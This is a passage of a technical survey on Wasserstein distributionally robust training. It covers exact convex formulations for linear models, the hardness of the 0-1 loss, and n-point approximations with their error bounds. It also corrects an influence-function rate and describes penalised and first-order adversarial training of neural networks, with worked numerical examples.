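$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$$

which is convex in θ. The crude bound Kε, which was four times too high for the one-ReLU network at u = 2, is exact here.

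For two points with margins 2 and 0.5, ‖θ‖_q = 1 and ε = 0.5, the average hinge loss is 0.25 before any attack and 0.75 in the worst case at u = 1. The attacker leaves the first point alone and moves the second by one unit, which raises its loss from 0.5 to 1.5. At u = ∞ each point moves by 0.5, so the margins fall to 1.5 and 0 and the average loss is 0.5. The average logistic loss rises from 0.30 to 0.80 at u = 1 and to 0.45 at u = ∞.

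The two kinds of training also differ when every margin exceeds 1 + ε‖θ‖_q. The hinge loss under standard adversarial training is then zero, its minimum. The W_1 objective still contains the term ε‖θ‖_q, so training keeps shrinking θ until some margins fall to 1 or below.

### Norm penalties as robustness

Practitioners have long added a multiple of a norm of θ to the training loss to prevent overfitting, usually choosing both the norm and the multiple by trial. In the formula above, the multiple is the radius of the Wasserstein ball, and the norm is dual to the one that measures distance between inputs. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2017) derives such penalties for a range of losses at u = 1. For regression with absolute error, the penalty is again ε‖θ‖_q. Quantile regression weights errors in one direction by τ and in the other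 by 1 − τ, and its penalty is ε‖θ‖_q times the larger of τ and 1 − τ.

They say El Ghaoui and Lebret were apparently the first to connect robustness in least squares to penalties of this kind. Xu and colleagues later derived the Lasso by limiting the changes to each input feature separately.

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues also raise an objection to the classical penalties. These correspond to an infinite cost for changing an outcome, as if no new outcome could ever occur. Suppose instead that changing an outcome costs c per unit. For the absolute error, the penalty becomes

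$$\varepsilon\max\big(\|\theta\|_q,\ 1/c\big)$$

With c = 1, all models with ‖θ‖_q ≤ 1 receive the same penalty, because the attacker does at least as well by changing outcomes as by changing inputs. Shrinking θ reduces the penalty only when ‖θ‖_q is above 1.

In classification, if the attacker can also change labels, the worst-case loss has an extra term that depends on the data. Flipping a label raises the logistic loss by the margin m, so the attacker gains most by flipping the labels of points that the model classifies correctly and most confidently. In the example with margins 2 and 0.5, suppose flipping a label has transport cost 1. The attacker then uses the whole budget to flip the first label, and the worst-case loss is 1.30, compared with 0.80 when labels are fixed.

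### Concave losses and maxima of concave pieces

The solutions so far have relied on linear predictions, but convex programming also handles more general models if the loss has the right shape as a function of the input.

The easiest losses to handle are concave in the data. Splitting a training point's mass between several locations then never helps the attacker, so the inner problem at u = 1 is to choose one displacement for each point. This means maximising an average of concave functions under a convex constraint on the displacements, so every local maximum is global. Concave losses are common in planning problems. For example, if a firm picks the cheapest of several plans once prices are known, its cost is the minimum of several linear functions of the prices, which is concave.

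Some losses in machine learning are instead the maximum of finitely many concave pieces ℓ_1, …, ℓ_K. The hinge loss of a linear classifier, for instance, is the larger of two linear functions, 0 and 1 − m. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn solve the inner problem for this class at u = 1 by letting the attacker divide each training point z_i among the pieces. A share s_ik goes to a place chosen to make piece k large. Written with shares and displacements, the problem is not concave, because the two are multiplied together. Replacing each displacement by v_ik, the share times the displacement, removes the difficulty:

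$$\max_{s,\,v}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{k=1}^K s_{ik}\,\ell_k\Big(z_i+\frac{v_{ik}}{s_{ik}}\Big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1n\sum_{i,k}\|v_{ik}\|_p\le\varepsilon,\quad\sum_k s_{ik}=1,\quad s_{ik}\ge 0$$

If ℓ_k is concave, each term is jointly concave in the share s_ik and the new variable v_ik. If s_ik = 0, then v_ik must also be 0, and the piece contributes nothing. If inputs must stay within a convex set, every destination z_i + v_ik/s_ik must also lie in that set.

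An earlier example had one training point at 0, the loss max(0, z − 1), no data beyond 2, and ε = 1. If the whole budget is spent moving a share s of the probability onto the sloping piece, that share moves a distance of 1/s and contributes s(1/s − 1) = 1 − s to the expected loss. Because no data can lie beyond 2, 1/s is at most 2, so s is at least ½. The loss is therefore largest at s = ½, where it equals ½, as before.

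This program finds the worst distribution for a fixed θ. To train a model, one replaces the program with its dual, a minimisation, and minimises jointly over θ and the dual variables. For a piecewise linear loss whose slopes are linear in θ, like the hinge loss, this joint problem is convex. With l_1 or l_∞ distances and linear constraints on the inputs, the inner problem is a linear program. But a loss can have a suitable shape as a function of the input and still be difficult to minimise over θ.

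### Why the 0-1 loss makes linear training hard

The 0-1 loss is such a case. For a fixed linear classifier at u = 1, moving the nearest points to the boundary first gives the exact worst-case error, as in the example with four points. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, examine what happens when θ varies as well. The dual for this loss is

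$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \Big\{\lambda\varepsilon+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max(0,\,1-\lambda d_i)\Big\},\qquad d_i=\frac{\max(0,m_i)}{\|\theta\|_q}$$

where d_i is the distance from point i to the boundary, or zero if the classifier gets the point wrong. Multiplying θ by a positive number changes none of the classifier's decisions, so one may scale θ until ‖θ‖_q = λ. Then λd_i is simply max(0, m_i), and the search over λ merges with the search over θ:

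$$\min_{\theta}\ \Big\{\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n R(m_i)\Big\}$$

Here R is the ramp loss, which equals 1 for negative margins, falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the margin goes from 0 to 1, and is 0 for larger margins. The formula resembles the one for the hinge loss, but the ramp loss is not convex because it is flat on both sides of its slope.

Two training points are enough to create a misleading local minimum. If the points are x = 1 with label +1 and x = 10 with label −1, a classifier that predicts the sign of xθ, where θ is a single number, cannot classify both correctly. With ε = 0.1, the objective has a local minimum of 0.6 at θ = 1, where the correctly classified point is 1 unit from the boundary, and a lower one of 0.51 at θ = −0.1, where the correctly classified point is 10 units away. The objective rises to 1 between them, at θ = 0, so gradient descent in small steps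 from a positive θ ends at the worse classifier.

Mixed-integer programming, which allows yes-or-no variables alongside continuous ones, can find the global minimum, but it becomes too slow for large training sets. Ho-Nguyen and Wright ran ordinary descent methods on a smoothed version of the objective, using artificial data that a straight boundary separates perfectly. They generated ten data sets of each kind and started from 20 random points on each. With 5 input coordinates, every run on a data set reached the same solution once there were 800 to 1,600 training points, depending on the distribution. With 40 coordinates, this took 6,400 to 12,800 points. They also prove that the unsmoothed objective has only one stationary point when the data are separable and the inputs are spherically symmetric. Real data rarely meet either condition, so these results do not rule out bad local minima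 in practice.

The flat part of the ramp loss limits the influence of mislabelled points. A mislabelled point far on the wrong side of the boundary adds no more loss than one just across it, whereas its hinge loss keeps growing with distance. When Ho-Nguyen and Wright flipped the labels of about 5% to 15% of the training points and moved those points further from the boundary, test error rose steeply with the hinge loss and changed much less with the ramp loss.

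For very small radii, the 0-1 problem over a W_1 ball has a simple solution. Let e be the lowest training error rate any classifier achieves. If a classifier with that error rate has its nearest correctly classified point at distance γ from the decision boundary, the attacker uses the whole budget on that point, and the worst-case error is e + ε/γ. Robust training therefore picks the classifier with the largest γ. Standard adversarial training gives no such preference, because if the data are separable and ε is below the largest possible γ, every classifier with γ above ε has zero robust error on the training points. The W_1 result holds only while ε is below the largest γ divided by n. With 1,000 training points and a largest γ of 0.5, the radius has to be under 0.0005.

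### Bounded inputs and a second ball

The penalty ε‖θ‖_q is exact only if inputs can take any value, which pixel intensities and blood glucose readings cannot. In a version of the hinge example with a single input coordinate, θ = 1 and both labels +1, the inputs are 2 and 0.5. If no input can be negative, the attacker uses half the budget to move the second point to 0 and the other half to move a quarter of the first point's mass there. The worst-case loss is then 0.625 instead of 0.75. The formula still gives an upper bound, but the exact value now depends on where the training points lie.

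For piecewise linear losses, the exact problem with bounded inputs is still a convex program, with additional variables and constraints. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues describe the problem for the logistic loss as intractable, though a decomposition algorithm by Luo and Mehrotra can still be used. With unbounded inputs, the dual variable λ can't be below ‖θ‖_q, since the attacker could then gain without limit, and at any higher λ the attacker does best to leave the input unchanged. Bounded inputs allow a smaller λ, and the attacker then maximises a convex loss minus a convex penalty, which can have several local maxima.

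Some extensions of the robust problem keep logistic regression convex. *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls* (Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues, 2024) combines a W_1 ball, meant to cover finite-sample error, with an attacker who can shift every input by up to α. If both use the same norm, the shift lowers each margin by α‖θ‖_q, and the loss at a point becomes log(1 + exp(−m + α‖θ‖_q)). Its slope in the margin is still at most 1, so with fixed labels the worst case is the average of these losses plus ε‖θ‖_q. In the example with margins 2 and 0.5 and α = ε = 0.5, the worst case is 0.95. The problem also stays convex when labels can change at a finite transport cost.

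A second Wasserstein ball is harder to accommodate. Selvi and colleagues suppose that the modeller also has an auxiliary data set, perhaps from another region or from a synthetic generator, and knows roughly how far its distribution is from the true one. The true distribution should then lie in the ball around the training sample and also in a ball around the auxiliary sample. Restricting the attacker to the intersection gives a smaller set and a less pessimistic model. But each destination x now has two prices. For every training point x_i and auxiliary point x̂_j, the attacker maximises

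$$\ell(\theta;x,y)-\lambda\|x-x_i\|-\hat\lambda\|x-\hat x_j\|$$

and the best x need not be either of the two points. Selvi and colleagues prove that the resulting training problem for logistic regression is NP-hard even with one point in each sample. The problem remains tractable for maxima of finitely many concave functions, so the hinge loss is easier here than the smoother logistic loss.

The method replaces the hard problem with a convex one whose value is never below the true worst case, and which can ignore the auxiliary data if they do not help. On ten standard classification data sets, with l_2 attacks of size 0.05 on the test inputs, it had the lowest mean error every time. The version with a single ball came second. The comparison somewhat favours the first method, because its synthetic data came from a generator fitted to three times as many real examples as the training set contained.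 More data cannot fully explain the result, though, since adversarial training on a mixture of the same two data sets did worse than the single ball, which used no auxiliary data.

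## Approximating the worst case by moving each training point once

The exact solutions for linear models do not carry over to most neural networks, so training a network requires an approximation to the worst-case distribution. At most one training point has to split in that distribution, so an attacker who cannot split points should be only slightly weaker. Such an attacker chooses one displacement δ_i for each training input x_i, under the shared budget. Deng and colleagues use this program, written out in the discussion of labels, when they work with a sample.

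This n-point program optimises over n displacement vectors instead of a distribution over all possible inputs. Every permitted choice of displacements gives a distribution in the ball around the sample, so the program's value never exceeds the true worst-case loss. The network's loss still has an irregular shape, so gradient ascent can stop at a poor local maximum.

Gao and Kleywegt introduced a more general version that splits each training point into K copies of weight 1/(nK) and moves each copy separately. As K grows, its value approaches the true worst case. *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* (Staib and Jegelka, 2017) took K = 1 and used the program to train neural networks.

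### The cost of keeping points whole

Suppose the loss changes by at most L per unit of movement in the input, and a worst-case distribution exists in which only one training point splits. Let D be the furthest that any of that point's mass moves. Staib and Jegelka state that the n-point program then falls short of the true worst case by at most LD/n.

1. Start from the worst-case distribution and return all the mass of point i₀ to x_{i₀}.
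2. This lowers the transport cost, so the new distribution is still in the ball. No point splits any more, so the n-point program allows it.
3. The returned mass has weight 1/n and had moved at most D, so the expected loss falls by at most LD/n.

The budget itself limits D. Even if point i₀ uses the whole budget, the average u-th power of the distance its mass moves is at most nε^u, so by Jensen's inequality the average distance is at most n^{1/u}ε. The shortfall is therefore at most

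$$L\,\varepsilon\,n^{(1-u)/u}$$

At u = 2, this bound is Lε/√n. At u = 1, it is Lε for every n, which is no better than the crude bound on the attack's whole effect.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. With pixel values between 0 and 1, no image can move further than about 55 in the l_2 norm, so the shortfall from forbidding splits is at most 0.0011L. A W_2 attack of radius 0.5 can raise the loss by up to 0.5L, so forbidding splits makes little difference at that radius.

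The 0-1 loss is discontinuous, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant L. Gao and Kleywegt instead assume that the loss changes by at most L times the distance plus a constant M. With K copies of each training point, the shortfall is then at most (M + LD)/(nK), provided the optimal dual variable λ* exceeds the growth rate κ. The 0-1 loss satisfies the assumption with L = 0 and M = 1, so the bound for K = 1 is 0.25 in the earlier example with four points at distances 0.1 to 0.4 from a decision boundary.

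| Exponent | n-point program | True worst-case error | Copies that make it exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 1 | 0.5 | 0.583 | 3 |
| u = 2 | 0.25 | 0.4375 | 4 |

At u = 1 the attacker wants to move a third of one point, which is possible with three copies of that point. At u = 2 it wants to move three quarters of the point, so four copies are enough.

Moving each training point once gives the exact worst case when the loss is concave in the input, and for linear regression with squared loss when u ≥ 2. *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (Sauldubois, 2026) shows that if the distribution at the centre of the ball gives no single point positive probability, an attacker who moves every point whole can get as close to the worst case as one who splits points, for any objective that is continuous in the Wasserstein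 distance.

### A sample too small to show the danger

The LD/n bound is vacuous if approaching the worst-case loss requires ever longer jumps, because D is then infinite. This happens, for example, when u = 1, ε = 0.05, the loss is max(0, x − 1), all the training inputs are at 0 and x has no upper limit. The true worst-case loss is then 0.05, but no distribution attains it.

In the n-point program, the displacements can total at most 0.05n. Because the loss is convex, the attacker does best to move a single point by the full amount. With 10 points, that point moves 0.5 and does not reach the sloping part of the loss. With 100 points, it moves 5 and its loss is 4, so the average loss is 0.04.

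| Training points | Furthest move | Value of the program |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 0.049 |

In general the value is ε − 1/n, or zero if that is negative. With 10 training points the program therefore gives zero, which implies that the model is perfectly robust, although changing one input in a thousand by 50 units would give an average loss of 0.049. Using 100 copies of each point in the program also gives 0.049. Here λ* and κ both equal 1, so Gao and Kleywegt's error bound does not apply, but their program still converges as K grows.

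### The ball must be centred on the sample

Deng and colleagues state the LD/n bound for a ball around the true distribution P, but their n-point program moves the points of a sample. The bound does not hold in that form because it does not include sampling error.

Suppose the input is −1 or 1 with equal probability, an attacker can move it anywhere, and the loss is x itself. At u = 2 and ε = 0.1, the attacker moves every point up by 0.1. The worst expected loss around P is therefore 0.1, and the program's value is the sample mean plus 0.1. For 100 training points, L = 1 and D = 0.1, so the bound allows a shortfall of only 0.001. But in 46% of samples the sample mean is −0.02 or lower, so the shortfall is at least 0.02.

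Staib and Jegelka centre the ball on the sample, as the proof requires. To cover P as well, the radius has to include the distance between the sample and P. Deng and colleagues define their influence function directly from the program, so the error does not affect it.

### How fast the trained parameters move

The adversarial influence function of Deng and colleagues is the derivative of the robust parameters with respect to ε at ε = 0. The name comes from robust statistics, where an influence function measures how an estimate changes when a small fraction of the data is contaminated.

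Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss with respect to θ. Let A_i be the matrix of mixed derivatives at training point i, which records how the gradient with respect to θ changes as the input moves. At the robust parameters, the average gradient over the displaced inputs is zero. Expanding this condition around the ordinary parameters gives

$$H\,\Delta\theta+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n A_i\,\delta_i\approx 0$$

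The attack changes the average gradient, and Δθ has to cancel that change. In standard adversarial training, each input moves a distance ε in its steepest direction φ_i, which has unit l_p norm. The parameters therefore start to move at the rate

$$-H^{-1}\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n A_i\phi_i$$

Deng and colleagues prove this for bounded data and parameters, a smooth loss, a strongly convex average training loss, and a non-zero input gradient at every training point. Their version has an extra factor, the average norm of the inputs, because they scale ε by it. They checked the formula on a linear regression with 500 simulated points, and the gap between the predicted and measured rates shrank as ε fell. For a network whose training has stopped short of a minimum, they suggest replacing the loss with a convex quadratic approximation.

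Calculating the rate takes one matrix inversion and no adversarial training. If the rate is I, robust training raises the loss on unaltered data by about ½ε²IᵀHI. Deng and colleagues study this increase for linear regression that uses m of M independent inputs, with random coefficients and unit variances throughout. They find that it is roughly proportional to m(M − m + 1), so it grows until about half of the inputs are in the model and then shrinks. The factor m comes from their scaling of ε, since the average norm grows with the number of inputs. With a fixed l_2 radius, the increase in loss would shrink with each added input.

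### Spending the whole budget on one point

For the Wasserstein problem at finite u, Deng and colleagues give a different rate:

$$-H^{-1}A_J\phi_J\;n^{(1-u)/u}$$

Here J is the training point with the largest input gradient in the dual norm. They derive the formula by giving the whole budget to that point, which can then move n^{1/u}ε while the others stay fixed. Its weight in the average is 1/n, so the last factor is (1/n) · n^{1/u}. For u > 1 this factor shrinks as n grows, so they conclude that more training data make the parameters less sensitive.

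The step that fails for u > 1 is the choice of attack. Let g_i be the dual norm of the input gradient at point i, and t_i the distance that point moves. For small ε, the attacker's gain is the average of g_i t_i. Hölder's inequality, with 1/u + 1/u* = 1, limits it to the amount in the small-radius formula of Bai and colleagues:

$$\frac1n\sum_i g_i t_i\ \le\ \Big(\frac1n\sum_i g_i^{\,u^*}\Big)^{1/u^*}\Big(\frac1n\sum_i t_i^{\,u}\Big)^{1/u}\ \le\ \varepsilon\,G,\qquad G=\Big(\frac1n\sum_i g_i^{\,u^*}\Big)^{1/u^*}$$

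For u > 1, the attacker reaches this limit by using the whole budget and making t_i proportional to g_i^{1/(u−1)}, which moves every point with a non-zero gradient. Moving only one point is optimal only if all the other gradients are zero. At u = 1, the gain is at most ε times the largest gradient, and the attacker can achieve it by moving only the point with that gradient.

When u = 2 and two training points have gradient norms 3 and 4, the steeper point can move √2·ε if the other stays still. The average loss then rises by 4·√2·ε/2 = 2.83ε. Moving the points by 0.85ε and 1.13ε respectively uses the same budget but raises the average loss by 3.54ε.

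The one-point attack is inefficient because, for u > 1, the first small movement of a point uses almost none of the budget. Starting from this attack, moving the other point by 0.1ε uses 0.5% of the budget and shortens the steeper point's move by only 0.0035ε. The other point's move adds 0.15ε to the average loss, and shortening the steeper point's move subtracts 0.007ε.

Using the whole budget on one point wastes more of it as the training set grows. If 50,000 points have equal gradients and u = 2, sharing the budget equally among them raises the loss about 224 times as much as moving one point. That one point would also move about 224ε, and the linear approximation is unlikely to hold over that distance.

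### The rate with a shared budget

Putting the best distances into the equation for Δθ gives a corrected rate for u > 1:

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n A_i\phi_i\Big(\frac{g_i}{G}\Big)^{1/(u-1)}$$

As u grows, the exponent 1/(u − 1) goes to zero and every weight goes to 1. The formula then becomes the one for standard adversarial training, because at u = ∞ each point has its own limit on how far it can move. The one-point formula instead tends to −H⁻¹A_Jφ_J/n, as if the other n − 1 points did not move. If a single point has the largest gradient, its weight goes to n and the other weights go to zero as u falls to 1, so the two formulas agree in that limit.

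The corrected rate is an average over the training points, with no separate factor that shrinks with n, so under suitable conditions it approaches a fixed value as the sample grows. The extra factor in the one-point formula cannot be right for the Wasserstein ball, because duplicating every training point doubles n but leaves the empirical distribution, the ball around it and the best robust parameters unchanged. At u = 2, however, the one-point formula gives a rate that is smaller by a factor of √2 after the duplication.

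Linear regression allows an exact comparison. Suppose three training points all have x = 1 and have outcomes 0, 3 and 3, and the model predicts xθ. Ordinary training with squared loss gives θ = 2 and a mean squared error of 2. At u = 2, robust training minimises √MSE + ε|θ|, which here is

$$\sqrt{(\theta-2)^2+2}+\varepsilon|\theta|$$

For small ε the minimum is at θ = 2 − √2·ε/√(1 − ε²), so the exact rate is −√2, or −1.41.

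At θ = 2, the residuals are 2, −1 and −1. The gradient norms are 8, 4 and 4, the mixed derivatives are 8, 2 and 2, and the steepest directions are +1, −1 and −1. H is 2 and G is √32, so the points move 1.41ε, 0.71ε and 0.71ε. The corrected rate is therefore −½·(8·1.41 − 2·0.71 − 2·0.71)/3 = −1.41. The one-point formula uses only the first point and gives −½·8/√3 = −2.31.

| Formula | Three points | Each point repeated 100 times |
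|---|---|---|
| Whole budget on one point | −2.31 | −0.23 |
| Shared budget | −1.41 | −1.41 |
| Exact | −1.41 | −1.41 |

The difference also affects the prediction of how much robust training increases the mean squared error on the unaltered data. This increase is proportional to the square of the rate, and its true value is about 2ε². The one-point formula predicts 5.3ε² for three points and 0.05ε² for 300, which would suggest that robust training barely increases the error on a large data set.

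### Budgets in a trained network

The appendix to Staib and Jegelka's paper already gives the correct way to share the budget, which is to move each point a distance proportional to its gradient norm raised to the power 1/(u − 1). They use this rule to attack a minibatch in one step, much as the sign method attacks a single image.

The training program stores a budget for every training image, which starts at ε. For each minibatch, it adds up the u-th powers of the stored budgets and redistributes the total among those images, so that images where the loss is steeper can move further. It then stores the new distances as the images' budgets and updates θ. Each transfer is between images in the same minibatch, but over many minibatches budget can spread across the whole training set. Training was less stable with small minibatches.

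On MNIST, with l_∞ distances and ε = 0.1, the stored budgets spread widely at u = 2 and clustered around 0.1 as u rose to 7. This is what the formula predicts, since an image with a gradient ten times as large moves ten times as far at u = 2 but only 1.5 times as far at u = 7.

In a test with a separate limit on each image, multi-step standard adversarial training produced the most robust networks. A multi-step version of the method at u = 2 did about as well as one-step standard adversarial training. Staib and Jegelka suggest that their program may not have reached the optimum, or that the network may have lost some protection against per-image attacks in learning to resist a stronger attacker. The test does not show which explanation is correct, and it also favoured standard training because it used the attack that such training prepares for.

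### Agreement with a general theorem

Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*, prove a general formula for the rate at which the best parameters move when 1 < u < ∞. It applies to any centre with a finite u-th moment, including an empirical distribution. In the notation used here, it is

$$-\,G^{\,1-u^*}\,H^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A\,\phi\,g^{\,u^*-1}\big]$$

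Since u* − 1 = 1/(u − 1), this is exactly the corrected formula when the expectation is an average over the training points.

The theorem covers the whole Wasserstein ball, so for u > 1 splitting points has no first-order effect. It requires a twice differentiable loss with limited growth, an invertible H, and robust parameters that approach the ordinary ones as ε goes to zero. The input gradient must also be non-zero almost everywhere, except where the mixed derivatives vanish. The norm exponent p must lie strictly between 1 and ∞, because under l_1 or l_∞ the steepest direction can jump as the gradient changes.

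A companion result shows that the best achievable worst-case loss rises with ε at rate G, calculated at the parameters that minimise the ordinary loss. If several values of θ minimise that loss, the rate is the smallest G among them. To first order, retraining therefore gains nothing over choosing the ordinary minimiser with the smallest G, because the parameters move by an amount of order ε and the benefit is of a smaller order.

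For linear regression at u = 2, Bartl and colleagues obtain a simple approximation:

$$\theta_\varepsilon\approx\theta-\varepsilon\,\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}}\;C^{-1}h(\theta)$$

C is the average of xxᵀ over the data. With l_2 distances, h(θ) is θ divided by its length. With l_∞ distances, which give the square-root Lasso, h(θ) is the vector of the coefficients' signs, and the formula holds if no coefficient is zero. If the inputs are uncorrelated with mean zero and unit variance, the approximation shrinks all coefficients by the same proportion with l_2 distances and moves each towards zero by the same amount with l_∞ distances. On 2,000 simulated observations with ten inputs, the approximate coefficients for the square-root Lasso closely matched the exact ones.

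The missing factor also matters for statistics. If the radius is 1/√n, the correct formula implies that robust training shifts the parameters by an amount of order 1/√n, the same order as the sampling error in the ordinary estimates. Bartl and colleagues show that the robust estimates keep the usual bell-shaped sampling distribution, but with a shifted centre. At u = 2, the one-point formula would give a shift of order 1/n, which is negligible compared with the sampling error.

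They also compare the rate with a result by Lam for Kullback-Leibler balls. When the divergence is at most ε², the worst expected loss rises at a rate of √2 times the standard deviation of the loss. An attacker who can only reweight the data gains from differences in loss between data points, whereas one who moves the data gains from the slope of the loss at each point. If all the data sit at one point, reweighting has no effect, but moving the data can still raise the loss.

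The accuracy of a first-order formula depends on the loss. In the example with a single ReLU, at u = 2, the formula is exact up to ε = 0.5, but at ε = 1 it gives a worst-case loss of 0.20 instead of 0.25. Sauldubois adds the second-order term for centres without atoms, assuming that the loss is strongly concave on the data and that the slope stays away from zero. For scalar inputs, this term is half the average of the product of the loss's second derivative and the squared first-order displacement. The theorem does not cover empirical distributions, because they have atoms. But in linear regression with squared loss at u = 2, the same calculation still gives the exact second-order term, ε²‖θ‖_q², for a sample.

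### Why local gradients can mislead at u = 1

At u = 1, the one-point formula gives the right rate for the n-point program when n is fixed and the loss is steepest at one training point. Each point can move at most nε, so every move shrinks with ε and local gradients determine the gain. The Wasserstein ball also allows the long jumps described earlier, which local gradients do not predict.

The true rate for the ball is the steepest average slope from any training point to any other input:

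$$\max_i\ \sup_{x'\ne x_i}\ \frac{\ell(\theta;x',y_i)-\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)}{\|x'-x_i\|_p}$$

In the single-ReLU example, the gradient at the data is 0.2, but the true rate is 1 because the average slope over a jump approaches 1 as the jump gets longer.

Logistic regression has the same problem. In the earlier example with margins 2 and 0.5 and ‖θ‖_q = 1, the largest gradient norm at a training point is 0.38, but the exact worst-case loss at u = 1 is the average loss plus ε‖θ‖_q, so the true rate is again 1. The parameters also change differently. With l_2 distances, the minimiser of the exact objective initially moves at the rate −H⁻¹θ/‖θ‖₂ as ε increases from 0. No training point has a special role in this rate, whereas the one-point formula depends on the mixed derivatives at the point with the smallest margin.

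With many training points, the local rate is accurate only for very small ε, even for the n-point program. If 1,000 points lie at 0 and the loss is max(0, x − 1), the gradient at the data is zero, so the local rate predicts no increase in loss. This is correct only up to ε = 0.001, the smallest radius at which the attacker can move a point to 1.

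## Training a neural network against a Wasserstein ball

No practical method finds the exact worst-case distribution for a neural network, and first-order formulas are reliable only for small radii. Training methods therefore replace the inner problem with a tractable one. Some fix the penalty λ instead of the radius ε, and some use the gradients at the data to determine how far each image moves. Others smooth the maximum or train a second network to search for it.

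### Penalised training

Sinha and colleagues drop the radius from the problem. The user picks λ, and training solves

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{x'}\Big\{\ell(\theta;x',y_i)-\lambda\|x'-x_i\|_2^2\Big\}$$

This is the dual problem at u = 2 without the search over λ. Each update has three steps:

1. Draw a training point (x, y).
2. Starting from x, run gradient ascent on the penalised loss to reach an attacked input x′. Sinha and colleagues used 15 steps.
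3. Hold x′ fixed and move θ against the gradient of the loss there.

A fixed λ suits minibatches, but the radius, which is the root-mean-square distance that the attacked points move, then changes as the network trains.

To see why the ascent works when λ is large, take a step size of 1/(2λ). Each step then replaces x′ by

$$x+\frac{1}{2\lambda}\nabla\ell(x')$$

Suppose the gradient changes by at most L per unit of movement. Each step then multiplies the distance between two searches with different starting points by at most L/(2λ). When λ exceeds L/2, this factor is below 1, so the search converges to the same point from any start. As shown earlier, this condition also makes the penalised loss concave. At λ = L, each step at least halves the error, so 15 steps reduce it by a factor of more than 32,000.

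A large λ also keeps the moves short. If the gradient at x has length g, the attacked point is at most g/(2λ − L) from x. At λ = L this bound is g/L, the distance over which the gradient could change by as much as its own length. The guarantee therefore covers moves short enough that the gradient at the data is still a fair guide, and it stops applying when attacks become hard to find.

For deep networks, L is unknown and may be very large. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues note that upper bounds on a simpler constant, the rate at which the output changes, reach about a million for AlexNet, an early image classifier. If L were that large, a point with a gradient of length 1 would move by at most a millionth at λ = L, and robust training would barely differ from ordinary training.

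Sinha and colleagues prove that, when the condition holds, training approaches a stationary point of the penalised objective as fast as stochastic gradient descent on an ordinary smooth loss. Stopping the ascent early adds an error that more updates neither remove nor increase.

The first experiment used points in the plane, with one class near the origin and the other further out, separated by a gap. About 70% of the points belonged to the inner class, so a robust classifier should push its boundary outwards. Penalised training pushed it further than ordinary training or training on one-step gradient attacks with an l_2 limit. The boundary was evenly round with exponential linear units but lopsided with ReLUs, which have no finite L.

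The MNIST experiments used a small convolutional network, with λ at about 0.37 for penalised training. The competing methods were given the radius that penalised training had reached. Every method labelled at least 99% of the unaltered test digits correctly, and penalised training gave the lowest error under multi-step attacks in both the l_2 and the l_∞ norm. At half that λ, which is outside the range of the guarantee, the methods performed more similarly. Penalised training did better against imperceptible changes than networks trained against large l_∞ changes, but worse against large ones. It took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training.

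The method also helped in a control task, where a program learns to balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. During robust training, an attacker altered the state that followed each push, subject to a penalty λ. Each trial ended after 400 steps or when the pole fell. The robust program and the one trained without the attacker both lasted about 400 steps under the original physics, but the robust one did much better when the physics changed.

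| Change to the physics | Steps, ordinary training | Steps, penalised training |
|---|---|---|
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

Penalised training has done less well on harder image data. Bui, Le and colleagues (2022) tried it as a baseline in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training* but could not get reasonable performance.

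### First-order distributional training

Bai, He and colleagues keep the radius fixed and let the gradients set the price. They work with u = 2, l_∞ distances and ε = 8/255. The first-order rule for sharing the budget then shifts image i in its sign direction by

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{g_i}{G}$$

where g_i is the l_1 norm of the image's gradient and G is the root mean square of these norms over the training set. Penalised training would, to first order, move the same image by g_i/(2λ). The rule therefore amounts to setting λ = G/(2ε) and revising it as the network changes.

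The difficulty is that G depends on every training image and changes with every update of θ. Bai and colleagues estimate it instead:

1. Compute gradients for a random 10% of the training set and estimate G from them.
2. Draw a minibatch, compute its own root mean square G_B, and give it the budget ε_B = εG_B/G.
3. Attack the minibatch in 20 small steps, each in proportion to the image's current gradient norm, and pull the images back if together they exceed ε_B.
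4. Update θ using the original and the attacked images.

Within its minibatch, image i moves by ε_B·g_i/G_B, which equals ε·g_i/G, so to first order its movement doesn't depend on which minibatch it is in. Suppose four images have gradient norms 1, 1, 3 and 5, so that G = 3. They should move ε/3, ε/3, ε and 5ε/3. If the first two form one minibatch and the last two form another, the budgets are ε/3 and 1.37ε. Giving both minibatches a budget of ε would move the first two images three times as far as they should go.

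The attack needs its own loss function. Cross-entropy keeps rising after an image is misclassified, so an attacker who maximises it would use shared budget on images the network already gets wrong. Bai and colleagues instead use a loss that compares the network's highest scores while the image is correctly labelled and is constant once it is misclassified. This loss gives no gradient on misclassified images, so they update θ with cross-entropy. The update follows TRADES, a form of adversarial training that adds to the ordinary loss a penalty for any difference between the predictions on the original and attacked images.

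The theory requires weaker assumptions about the loss than penalised training does, since the loss must not change too fast but its gradient may. However, it shows only that the error becomes small compared with ε as ε shrinks, and gives no bound at ε = 8/255. Splitting the budget by minibatch also weakens the attack somewhat. In tests on five networks, accuracy was up to 7.3 percentage points higher than under an attack on all the images together, but only 0.03 points higher on one network.

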